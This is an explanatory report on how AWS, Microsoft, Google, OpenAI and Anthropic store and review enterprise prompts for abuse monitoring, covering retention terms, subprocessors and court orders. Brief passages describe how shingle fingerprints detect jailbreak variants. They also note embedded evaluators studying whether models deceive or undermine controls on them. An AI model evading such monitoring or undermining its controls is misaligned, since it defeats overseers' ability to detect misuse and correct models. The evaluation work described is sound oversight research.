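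A company can prevent this with a service control policy, a rule that applies to all its AWS accounts and overrides the permissions of people inside them. AWS publishes two versions. One blocks every mode except `none`. The other permits storage for automated checks but blocks the two modes that allow human review, which makes Fable 5 and its successors unavailable. A bank could use the stricter policy everywhere except in one account where its lawyers have approved the terms.

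The policy blocks changes, but it doesn't set the mode. *Automate Bedrock Zero Data Retention Across All Accounts in Your Organization* warns that new accounts start at `inherit`, so an administrator must also set each one to `none`. The setting applies to one Region at a time, so a company with 50 accounts, each using ten Regions, would need to set the mode 500 times, which is best done with a script.

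This also means InfoQ's June advice was incomplete. It told companies that had turned on sharing during Fable 5's first three days to restore zero retention by deploying the blocking policy. The policy alone would have left the old setting in place, so they also needed to change the mode back.

The per-Region rule probably also explains Classmethod's failed request in July. The tester had already set up data retention and could call Fable 5 from Virginia, but the request was refused in Tokyo, where the account may still have had no setting.

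An unconfigured account can't accidentally use Fable 5, because the model runs only with `aws_review`. The risk is with models whose default terms include some data retention, such as most of OpenAI's models on Bedrock.

### OpenAI's models keep only flagged traffic

For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps requests for up to 30 days if a classifier flags them, and uses software to check them. It keeps no other requests for abuse detection. AWS lists no such retention for four open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Eligible customers can also ask their AWS account team for full ZDR.

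This is less storage than OpenAI's default for its direct customers. AWS does not share the retained text with OpenAI and mentions human review only for the Anthropic models. A bank that wants an OpenAI model but has no ZDR agreement might therefore prefer to buy it through Bedrock.

As with PSP, the weakness is that the classifier may not flag any of an intruder's requests if each looks ordinary on its own. AWS would then have no text to compare, whereas with Fable 5 it would have the text of every request.

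### The zero-retention period that ends on December 31

The temporary ZDR that Anthropic offered to companies eligible for EFS runs through December 31, 2026 on Bedrock, and AWS does not appear to have extended it. AWS's retention page, revised after Fable 5.2 came out, still ties ZDR to EFS eligibility and gives no later date. Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers, so there is also less reason for an extension.

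When AWS approves an account for ZDR on a model, it adds `none` to the modes the model accepts for that account. Until January 1, AWS therefore keeps nothing, whether the bank's project is set to `none` or to `aws_review`. If AWS then withdraws `none`, a project set to `none` will start getting errors, while one set to `aws_review` will keep working and AWS will start storing its prompts. A bank that would rather lose the model for a few days than have its prompts stored should set its projects to `none` before the end of December.

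## Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud: who reviews flagged prompts

Microsoft and Google both let their own employees read some flagged prompts, and both exempt certain customers, mostly large ones. They differ more in how they treat Anthropic's models. On Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for renting out AI models, Anthropic handles prompts to Claude itself. On Google Cloud, Google logs the prompts sent to Anthropic's strongest models and requires customers to share at least some of those logs with Anthropic.

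### How Microsoft monitors the models it sells

Microsoft runs models from OpenAI and some other developers on its Azure cloud and sells them under its own terms. It calls them Azure Direct Models. OpenAI has no access to the prompts or answers, according to Microsoft's data-privacy documentation, last revised in October 2025. If the bank's coding agent uses one of these models, anyone who reviews a flagged prompt works for Microsoft.

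Microsoft's April 2026 description of its process puts automated checks before any human review. A classifier first checks each prompt and answer for harmful content and rates its severity. Other software scores the customer's behaviour over time, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether it looks deliberate, as repeated jailbreak attempts do. If either check raises suspicion, Microsoft may have a language model examine a sample of the customer's prompts and answers. It does not store the text for this automated review. A Microsoft employee may review prompts and answers if the model's confidence is too low or the model is unavailable, and Microsoft keeps a separate store of text for these human reviews.

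Reviewers may also read prompts that no classifier flagged, if they belong to a pattern that looks abusive. Microsoft does not explain how it obtains the earlier prompts in a pattern, and it may only sample later ones. The pattern score seems to depend heavily on content that the classifier has already rated harmful, so an intruder who asks only ordinary-looking questions about the bank's payments service might never raise it.

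Microsoft is more specific than most providers about how its reviewers get access. They look up individual requests by ID from locked-down computers, after a team manager approves the access. If the customer's Foundry resource is in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there too. Microsoft keeps the stored text in the geography the customer chose, even if it processed the request elsewhere, whereas AWS keeps Bedrock logs wherever it processed the request.

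How long Microsoft keeps the text is harder to find out. In March 2024 it stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, according to documentation quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review* (2024). Microsoft added AI review to the documentation that November, and the documentation now describes sampling without giving a time limit. In January 2026, a moderator on Microsoft's support forum still gave the figure of 30 days in reply to Lesson's *How can I get a zero data retention agreement* (2026). That may be the current limit or a leftover from the older system, so a bank that needs the exact period should get it in writing.

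### Who can turn off human review at Microsoft

Customers with very sensitive data can apply for Modified Abuse Monitoring. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and it may apply stricter criteria to some advanced models. A large bank would probably qualify, but the small software company that sells it a coding agent might not.

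Once Microsoft approves the application, it no longer stores prompts for abuse review, and its staff no longer read them. Software still checks each request as it passes through. If it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on. Microsoft presumably keeps a record of earlier flags, such as a running score, since it could not otherwise tell that abuse was recurring.

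Microsoft warns that without human review, "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate", but it doesn't say how much less. Without reviewers to correct its classifier, Microsoft may miss some attackers and wrongly suspect more penetration testers. It still notifies customers without human review when it suspects abuse, and advises them to be ready to reply to avoid an interruption in service.

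A customer can verify that storage is off by looking for `ContentLogging` in the settings of its Foundry resource. The entry appears with the value `false` if Microsoft has turned storage off, and is missing if storage is still on.

Modified Abuse Monitoring falls short of full zero retention, though people often treat the two as the same. In the thread that Lesson started, one moderator replied that Microsoft had no public zero-retention plan, while another recommended Modified Abuse Monitoring as the way to get zero retention. As at OpenAI, the setting leaves application state in place, and that data stays in the customer's Azure resource until the customer deletes it. *Data Storage in Azure OpenAI Service* (Agustinmantaras, 2025) warned that clearing a chat on the screen left the conversation in storage, and that the customer had to send a separate delete command.

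Preview features, which Microsoft releases early for testing, can have different rules. Under its general preview terms, Microsoft may store prompts and outputs to monitor for abuse, and its employees may review whatever its automated systems flag. A customer with Modified Abuse Monitoring should check that it covers a preview model before sending that model anything confidential.

### Claude in Foundry is Anthropic's responsibility

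Microsoft Foundry lists Claude alongside OpenAI's models and bills for it through Azure, but customers must accept Anthropic's terms. Anthropic "operates the inference and is the data processor", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Microsoft is the processor for some other outside models, which it runs on demand. Azure OpenAI's zero-retention guarantees do not cover Claude, as a reply on Microsoft's support forum pointed out, so a bank with Modified Abuse Monitoring would need a separate agreement with Anthropic.

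Microsoft still runs the endpoint that receives the requests, and it handles log-ins and billing. As of April 2026, Microsoft also gave Anthropic the customer's contact details and usage volume.

That month, Meyer (2026), in *Clarification Need*, asked Microsoft's forum what Anthropic kept and for how long. The accepted answer was that no public document gave a retention period for Claude on Foundry, and that customers should not assume Anthropic kept nothing. Anthropic's documentation is now clearer about where the text is. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two options as of late November:

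- Under "Hosted on Azure", Anthropic runs Claude on Microsoft's infrastructure and stores any retained text there, including text that its safety systems have flagged for Anthropic to review. Classifier scores, identifiers and usage data go to Anthropic's own systems.
- Under "Hosted on Anthropic", Claude runs on Anthropic's infrastructure.

Fable and Mythos are available only under the second option. A bank that chose Foundry to keep its prompts inside Azure therefore can't keep them there when it uses Anthropic's strongest models.

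The first option, or at least its description, has also changed. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that flagged content could leave Azure for review by Anthropic's staff even under "Hosted on Azure". It quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, had refused to allow Claude through Foundry because of how the service handled data. Storing flagged text in Azure may address part of that concern, but Anthropic still reviews the text. European customers also can't keep processing within Europe, because the only regional option is the United States.

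Retention depends on the customer's terms with Anthropic. Microsoft advertised zero data retention for highly sensitive work when Claude became generally available on Foundry, but Anthropic's 30-day rule for Fable and Mythos applies there too. In June, Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers evaluated the retention terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. It was selling the same model to Foundry customers at the time, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

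Anthropic recommends that Foundry customers keep their own activity logs for at least 30 days. A bank that kept these logs could investigate a stolen key without asking Anthropic for transcripts.

### Gemini prompts and the 90-day limit

On Google's Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI, the monitoring rules depend on the model. For ordinary Gemini models, Google uses classifiers to detect suspicious activity. If the activity needs investigation, Google may log the customer's prompts, and authorised employees may read them. The employees may then ask the customer for an explanation, and Google can suspend the account if the problem continues.

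Google keeps these prompts for up to 90 days, in the region the customer selected for the project. The 30-day figure sometimes given for Gemini is out of date for these models, although Google applies a 30-day limit to some stronger ones. Google promises that its logs for ordinary Gemini models comply with Access Transparency, a service that gives customers records of access by Google's staff. Unlike Microsoft, Google does not say on its abuse-monitoring page where its reviewers are.

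This logging applies only to customers who use Google Cloud under its standard online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract, are exempt by default. In 2025, Google also exempted customers with invoiced billing accounts, but it no longer lists that exemption. A company that relied on it may now be subject to logging.

In August 2026, customers on Google's online terms could request an exemption through a form, and if Google approved it, Google stored none of their prompts for abuse monitoring. By late November, Google had removed the form from its instructions, which left the Master Agreement as the only documented exemption. Customers approved before then may want to ask whether their exemption is still valid.

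The exemption also limits what Google can investigate. If someone stole a key from a bank with a Master Agreement and used it to send requests to Gemini, Google's classifiers could still flag each request, but only the bank's logs could show what the thief was doing.

Google can still store an exempt customer's text when the customer uses certain other features. If Gemini uses Google Search to check its answer, Google stores the search queries for up to three days. If Gemini uses Google Maps, Google stores prompts, context and output for 30 days. Customers can't turn off this storage without giving up the feature. For customers who need zero retention, Google Cloud recommends a different search tool, Web Grounding for Enterprise.

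### A separate rule for Google's own frontier model

Google has another set of terms for what it calls Google Frontier Models, a category that so far includes only Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on October 1 that Google was offering Argon first to a select group of trusted cyber defenders. These users are the most likely to send requests that look like attacks, so a classifier that examines one prompt at a time would probably raise many false alarms.

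Google may log both prompts and responses for this model for up to 30 days, even if nothing has been flagged. It stores the logs inside the customer's environment, so they don't break the promise Google makes in its service terms. In the July 2026 version, Google promised not to store outputs "outside Customer's Account" without the customer's permission or instruction, and not to store prompts outside it for longer than it needs to produce the output.

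For customers with a Master Agreement, Google has no right to have people review these logs, and it says the arrangement meets zero data retention (ZDR) standards. That uses the term loosely, since Google may still store up to a month of prompts. For customers on the online terms, Google's employees may read flagged prompts.

Google's software turns the logged text into "anonymized shingles" and analyses usage patterns. In text analysis, shingles are short, overlapping runs of words. For example, the three-word shingles in "why is the fee wrong" are "why is the", "is the fee" and "the fee wrong". Google does not explain how long its shingles are or how it anonymises them, but shingling is generally well suited to catching near-copies of a text.

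Suppose an attacker sends a 40-word prompt, then changes one word in the middle and sends it again. Each version contains 38 three-word runs, or shingles, and the change affects three of them. If no shingle repeats within a prompt, the two versions share 35 of 41 distinct shingles, or about 85%. Unrelated prompts would share almost none. Google could spot hundreds of slight variations on one jailbreak this way, even if it compared only codes computed from the shingles. Like other fingerprints of wording, shingles would not connect two suspicious questions on different subjects.

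### The Advanced AI Safety Addendum

Google applies its strictest logging rules to other companies' most capable models, which it designates as "Advanced AI". The list includes all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. In August, it included only Claude models.

Before using any of these models in a project, a customer must accept Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*. Accepting it gives Google the instruction that its general terms require to store prompts and answers outside the customer's account, for up to 30 days. Google logs all prompts and answers, whether or not a classifier has flagged them. Software reviews the logs, and authorised staff may read them when necessary. The version that Google published on May 27, 2026 allowed storage for up to 60 days. The July 30 version reduced the limit to 30 days and let Google agree to exceptions in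 writing.

Anyone with the platform's administrator role can accept the Addendum by confirming that they have authority to bind the company. At a bank, a senior programmer might have that role and accept without asking the lawyers. Google advises companies to restrict the relevant permission or disable the models. Customer-managed keys don't protect Google's abuse-monitoring logs, because Google doesn't use them to encrypt any of those logs.

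Google Cloud customers who use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must turn on log sharing with Anthropic, which requires it for abuse monitoring. Amazon dropped the same requirement on September 1. Google does not name versions 5.1 and 5.2 in its sharing rule, so it is unclear whether their logs also go to Anthropic.

In August, Google mentioned only its own tools when describing how Advanced AI logs are analysed. By late November, it said that both "Google and Model Providers" analyse them. Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore use software to read logs of their own models on Google Cloud. That software could run inside Google's systems without sending the developer a copy of the logs, but Google does not specify where it runs. A bank that uses Fable 5.2 should ask Google whether any text leaves Google's systems and whether Anthropic's employees can read it.

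Customers can get an exemption for some models, but only if the developer offers ZDR and approves the project. They can also choose a model outside the Addendum. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, falls under it only when used within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Oddly, this means Google would log all of a verified penetration tester's requests under that programme, but the Addendum would not cover an ordinary programmer's requests to the same model.

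### One flagged prompt on three services

Suppose someone on the bank's security team asks for a script that copies saved passwords from a web browser, to show colleagues how such a theft works. A classifier on each service flags the request, and the account has no exemption.

If the request goes to an OpenAI model sold by Microsoft, a language model may examine it first. If that model classifies the request as harmless with high confidence, probably nobody reads it. If its confidence is low, a Microsoft employee may read the prompt and the answer, but OpenAI's employees may not.

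If the request goes to an ordinary Gemini model, Google may store the prompt for up to 90 days, and a Google employee may read it. Google's rule for these models mentions logging prompts but not answers, so the reviewer might not be able to tell whether Gemini wrote the script or refused.

If the tester's request goes to Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud, Google logs the prompt and the answer, along with everything else the team sends to the model. Google may scan these logs with software, and its staff may read them. Anthropic may also receive them, and its rules let approved reviewers read flagged conversations.

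| Model and terms | Text kept for abuse monitoring | Whose staff may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI model sold by Microsoft, default | A sample, for human review | Microsoft's |
| The same, with Modified Abuse Monitoring | None | Nobody's |
| Gemini, online terms | Prompts under investigation, for up to 90 days | Google's |
| Gemini, Master Agreement | None | Nobody's |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Google's and Anthropic's |

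The exemptions in the table apply to the holder of the cloud account. If the tester's request reaches Gemini through the account of a software supplier on the online terms, a Google employee may read it, even if the bank has a Master Agreement with Google.

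## Contractors, moderation vendors, software suppliers and outside assessors

A flagged prompt can also reach people who work for neither the model developer nor the cloud host. OpenAI, for example, may pass samples of flagged text to contractors, some in the Philippines. Companies hired by the customer or its software supplier also accumulate copies of prompts. A ZDR agreement with the model developer does not bind those companies.

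### What the subprocessor lists show

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of their subprocessors. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) named 19 outside companies and five of its own affiliates. Anthropic named 20 companies in the version that ConductAtlas archived on July 21. All the companies mentioned in ConductAtlas's automated summary of the October 15 version were already there in July, so Anthropic's list had probably changed little.

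Both lists give each company's function and location. Neither has a column for access to prompts, and OpenAI's notes address such access only for support and moderation.

| Function | OpenAI's suppliers | Anthropic's suppliers | Stated access to customer content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud hosting | Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon, Cerebras | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir (government only) | No statement |
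| Network | Cloudflare | Cloudflare | No statement |
| Moderation | TaskUs, Accenture, Cinder | None | Samples of flagged content |
| Customer support | TaskUs, Accenture, Intercom, Salesforce, Pylon | Intercom, Nutun, Boldr, Sentry | At OpenAI, what the customer shares in a support case; at Anthropic, no statement |
| Data storage, transfer and analytics | Snowflake, Confluent, Fivetran | Twilio | No statement |
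| Fraud and identity checks | None | Sift, Arkose Labs, Persona, Yoti | No statement |
| Search and speech | None | Brave, TurboPuffer, ElevenLabs | No statement |
| Log-in, billing, email and links to other apps | WorkOS, Okta, Merge | WorkOS, Stripe, Iterable | No statement |

A company's function often suggests what it receives. A cloud host that runs the model needs the whole prompt, Brave needs the search query, and ElevenLabs needs the text it turns into speech. Stripe handles payments and has no obvious use for a prompt.

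Sift and Arkose Labs look for fraud, which they could do from account and device data alone, but Anthropic's list doesn't show whether they do. Sentry collects reports of software errors. Depending on how programmers set it up, a report can include the data the software was handling when it failed, which could be a prompt.

OpenAI marks Snowflake, Confluent and Cinder as companies it doesn't use for API customers with ZDR, so they probably handle some stored content for everyone else. TaskUs and Accenture aren't marked this way, most likely because they also do customer support, which ZDR customers can still use. But OpenAI keeps certain flagged images for manual review even under ZDR, and its list doesn't show whether contractors do that review.

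The lists also have to include only suppliers that handle personal data for the customer, which is how both companies' data processing agreements define a subprocessor. A supplier that received only the bank's source code, with no names in it, would not have to be listed. The bank would have to rely on the confidentiality terms elsewhere in its contract.

Subprocessors have their own suppliers. Cloudflare, which is on both lists, publishes a further list that includes its affiliates in more than a dozen countries (Cloudflare, 2025).

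### The contractors who moderate flagged content

When OpenAI's models flag content as a breach of its policies, OpenAI may share samples with the moderation companies to help with review and enforcement. Cinder supplies the software. TaskUs does the work in the Philippines, and Accenture does it in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. OpenAI limits storage on the moderation platform to the length of the review, but sets no maximum for that length.

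This applies to the API and to ChatGPT Business. For ChatGPT Enterprise, the contractors moderate only GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT), and they review private GPTs only if the customer asks. The contractors' listed work therefore excludes a bank employee's ordinary Enterprise chats but includes the prompts that the bank's coding agent sends through the API, unless the account has an exemption.

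OpenAI last updated the list about six weeks before it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), so the list's notes don't cover the newer settings. Private Retention rules out human review unless the law requires it, which should exclude contractors as well as employees. Safety Retention allows human review of flagged content, and OpenAI could presumably use TaskUs or Accenture for that review.

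Anthropic lists no moderation contractor, which fits its promise that only a small group of approved reviewers can open the conversations it retains from its strongest models. It stores data in the United States but may carry out safety reviews in any country where it or its affiliates operate, so some of those reviewers may be outside the United States.

### Notice of a new subprocessor, and the right to object

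Customers of both companies agree in advance to the use of subprocessors, and then get a limited chance to object to new ones.

Under its data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, OpenAI announces changes to its list of subprocessors by blog post, in-product notice or other reasonable means. It sends email only to customers who have subscribed. A customer has 30 days from the notice to object to a new subprocessor. If a customer objects, OpenAI tries to offer an alternative. If the two sides haven't settled the matter within another 30 days, either may end the services that depend on the new subprocessor, and OpenAI refunds any fees already paid for later periods.

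Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* promises reasonable notice before a new subprocessor gets access to personal data, which OpenAI's clause does not. But customers have only 15 days to object, must have reasonable grounds related to privacy or security, and are treated as consenting if they don't respond. If a customer objects, the two sides must look for a solution in good faith, but the clause gives the customer no right to cancel if they don't find one.

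So neither company gives its customers a veto. A customer who objects to a new OpenAI contractor may have to accept it or stop using the model.

The right to object also doesn't clearly cover changes at existing subprocessors. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed 16 countries where Microsoft processed data for it. By July 2026, it listed 23. OpenAI promises notice of any change to the list, but the right to object applies to an "additional Sub-processor", and Microsoft was already on the list.

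Customers that buy through a software company have less time to object. Suppose OpenAI announces a new moderation contractor on March 1, and the company that sells the bank its coding agent passes on the news three weeks later. The bank would have nine days left to persuade that company to object. If Anthropic had made the announcement, the objection period would already have ended.

After a customer leaves, Anthropic has 30 days to delete the customer's data, including the copies its subprocessors hold. It may keep what it needs to combat harmful use, and the clause sets no end date for that exception.

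### Contract workers at Meta and the breach at Mixpanel

In the best-known recent case, Business Insider reported in August 2025 that contract workers hired through the outside firms Outlier and Alignerr had read users' conversations with Meta's AI. The workers said they saw names, phone numbers, email addresses and photos. Meta replied that it had strict policies on access to personal data and limited what contractors saw.

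These workers were helping to improve Meta's AI, not looking for misuse, and the conversations came from consumer products. Businesses that buy API access from OpenAI get different terms, since OpenAI doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in. The case still shows that reviewers can see personal details despite company policies meant to prevent it. Removing all names and account numbers beforehand isn't a complete solution, because moderators often need to read them to decide whether a message is fraudulent.

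The breach at Mixpanel involved a different kind of data. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to track activity on the website where programmers manage their API accounts. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on November 9, 2025 that an attacker had got into part of its systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data on November 25, and OpenAI published its account the next day.

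The attacker may have obtained:

- the name and email address on the account
- an approximate location (city, state and country)
- the operating system and browser
- the websites that had referred the person
- organisation or user IDs

The data contained no prompts, responses, API usage records, passwords, API keys, payment details or government IDs. OpenAI first said the breach affected API users. In December, it added a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent in help-centre tickets or logged in to the API site. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

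ZDR would not have helped, because it covers customer content and Mixpanel had account data. But the stolen details could help an attacker reach customer content later. An email that greets the bank's developer by name and quotes the right organisation ID looks convincing. If the developer followed its link to a fake log-in page and entered a password, the attacker might be able to open the account, create an API key and download any uploaded files. OpenAI warned customers about such emails and recommended multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password.

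OpenAI's July 2026 list has no entry labelled "analytics", but OpenAI may still have an analytics supplier. A company that studies how programmers use a website may handle only OpenAI's own account data, in which case the list doesn't have to include it.

### Suppliers on the customer's side

The software company that sold the bank its coding agent also has suppliers, and the bank is less likely to have heard of them than of the companies the model developer hired.

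Google's *Big Sur AI Subprocessors* (2025) shows how many suppliers a single product can involve. Google Cloud and Amazon host it, OpenAI and Microsoft Azure run the language models, and Datadog provides "performance analytics". Although Google develops its own models, text from this product may go to OpenAI, so a customer who checked only Google's model terms would miss the terms that apply.

The terms may also vary by model within one product. In May 2026, the German company BRYTER drafted *Addendum Claude* (2026), which adds terms to its ordinary data processing agreement for customers who use Claude in its product BEAMON AI. A customer who signed the ordinary agreement years ago therefore has reason to check whether it covers a model that a programmer has just selected.

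#### Gateways

Gateways that relay requests to model providers handle both the prompt and the answer, and some keep both for a long time. According to LiteLLM's *Data Retention Policy*, LiteLLM Cloud keeps prompts, generated content, logs and usage figures for as long as the customer's account is active and for 30 days after the customer closes it. Enterprise customers can set the retention period for active data to between zero and 365 days.

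Suppose the bank's software supplier has a zero-data-retention agreement with OpenAI but has sent every request through LiteLLM Cloud on the default setting for two years. LiteLLM would hold two years of prompts that OpenAI had not kept, about 24 times as much as OpenAI would hold under its ordinary 30-day limit. The supplier could still truthfully tell the bank that it has the agreement with OpenAI.

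LiteLLM's policy is undated, and several of its time limits include the words "adjust as needed", apparently left over from a template. A business that depends on a particular limit would be wise to have it written into the contract.

#### Debugging and moderation tools

A programmer who wants to know why an agent gave a wrong answer usually has to see the prompt. Many software companies therefore use tracing tools, which record each step the agent took. The OpenTelemetry specification leaves prompts out of these records by default, but a programmer can turn them on while debugging and forget to turn them off. If an outside company runs the tool, it collects the bank's prompts under its own terms. It is unclear from Google's label for Datadog whether Datadog receives only response times or the text as well.

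ZDR can lead a customer to share prompts with another company. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring responsible for any moderation and reporting that the law requires of them. A small software company that can't do this itself may hire a moderation service, which would have to see the text. That service might keep the text for months to improve its classifiers, and OpenAI's ZDR terms would not prevent this. OpenAI's own moderation endpoint is safer because OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring log or application state for it.

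#### Tools that the agent calls

Agents often connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server is the program an agent connects to, such as one that lets it search and add to a bug tracker. OpenAI warns that these servers, like other outside tools, have their own data retention policies.

Suppose the bank's agent finds the fault in the overdraft fee and files a bug report containing the test record that exposed it, including a real customer's name and balance. OpenAI discards the prompt under ZDR, but the report stays in the bug tracker until somebody deletes it, and everyone with access to the tracker can read it. OpenAI's promise to store data in a chosen region doesn't cover the tracker either, because the promise excludes other companies' services.

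OpenAI's web search is not covered by the agreements that American health-privacy law requires when it searches the live internet. OpenAI can cover searches of stored pages if the request comes from a project with zero data retention (ZDR) inside an organisation that also has ZDR.

A bank could reduce these risks by limiting the agent to a short list of approved tools and keeping the most sensitive ones on its own machines. The bank would lose some convenience, since much of an agent's usefulness comes from the systems it can reach.

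### Outside assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers work inside the companies and examine their models and safety practices. The published terms don't clearly give any of these researchers access to customer content.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

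METR's employee-like access presumably doesn't let it read the customer conversations that Anthropic retains from its strongest models, because Anthropic's own employees can't read them by default. Anthropic would have to add METR staff to its small group of approved reviewers, and it has not announced doing so.

METR's first report under the arrangement was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and customers' prompts would be of little use in answering that question. *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland to a British parliamentary committee, describes the material METR received as "internal data and documents". That phrase is too vague to show whether the material included customer content.

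Anthropic also works with Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators. Accenture is one of the companies that moderate flagged content for OpenAI, so a customer who sees its name on a document can't tell from the name alone whether it is working as an evaluator or a moderator.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the fullest terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under those terms, its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and study many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs.

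Transluce's terms do not mention customer content. Transcripts from training runs might include text from people who had let OpenAI train on their conversations, but API customers are in that group only if they opted in. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, so its report should show whether it asked to read customers' conversations.

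Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use at OpenAI. The areas Apollo Research named do not include customer traffic.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for matters such as a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest and publication, but none specifically for customer data. If assessors see customers' prompts, it will most likely be while assessing OpenAI's monitoring systems, which the announcement includes in the work. Real flagged requests would teach an assessor the most about how often a misuse classifier is wrong. OpenAI could instead provide invented requests or its own staff's traffic, but these would be somewhat less realistic.

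Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. The narrower terms are reassuring for a bank worried about its prompts, but a disadvantage for anyone who wants independent evidence of how OpenAI handles those prompts.

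Assessors could provide some of that evidence without reading any prompts. METR could count the entries in Anthropic's log of reviewers' access to retained conversations, check whether a flag or an investigation explains each one, and publish the totals. Customers would then know how often people read their text, which neither company's terms state.

How much detail customers would get is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping rival developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic would have less reason to redact a count of how often its staff opened customers' conversations, because the number would be of little use to competitors.

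## Courts, police and mandatory reports of child abuse material

In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to stop deleting many of its customers' prompts and answers, regardless of its retention terms. The order did not cover customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had no stored text from them to preserve. Police can also demand whatever a provider has stored. American law on child abuse images leads providers to keep some content even under ZDR.

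### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models. It also alleged that people used ChatGPT to read articles without paying, and the conversation logs were the obvious place to look for evidence of this. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve all the logs, but asked OpenAI whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

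On May 13, Wang (2025) changed course in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* and directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. She was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete their chats.

OpenAI (2025) objected that the publishers had no evidence for this theory and that it made no sense for the API, where customers can't delete individual monitoring logs. That seems right, since a fixed 30-day limit deletes logs whether or not they're incriminating. But Wang kept the API in the order, and on June 26, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge. He called the publishers' theory a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*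 (2025).

The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR), according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, which the court excluded at a hearing on May 27, or ChatGPT Edu.

The order contains no exemption for ZDR. OpenAI says it never stored ZDR customers' prompts and answers, so it had nothing to preserve. This fits the order's wording, which covered logs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted and did not require it to start recording. But OpenAI's assurance covered only ZDR endpoints. If the bank had sent a batch job, which OpenAI stores even for ZDR customers, the order might have covered the results.

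OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It also had to continue preserving output from accounts the two sides had agreed on.

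In October 2025, OpenAI said it was holding user data from April to September of that year, and that only a small legal and security team could open it. The period probably starts before the order because OpenAI still had logs up to 30 days old when the order arrived. So an American bank's API prompt from June 2025, which OpenAI would normally have deleted by the end of July, may still exist. OpenAI gave no date for deleting the data.

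### The demand for 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read the logs. They first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. They later asked for 120 million, and OpenAI proposed a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample left out API customers and ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu and Business plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

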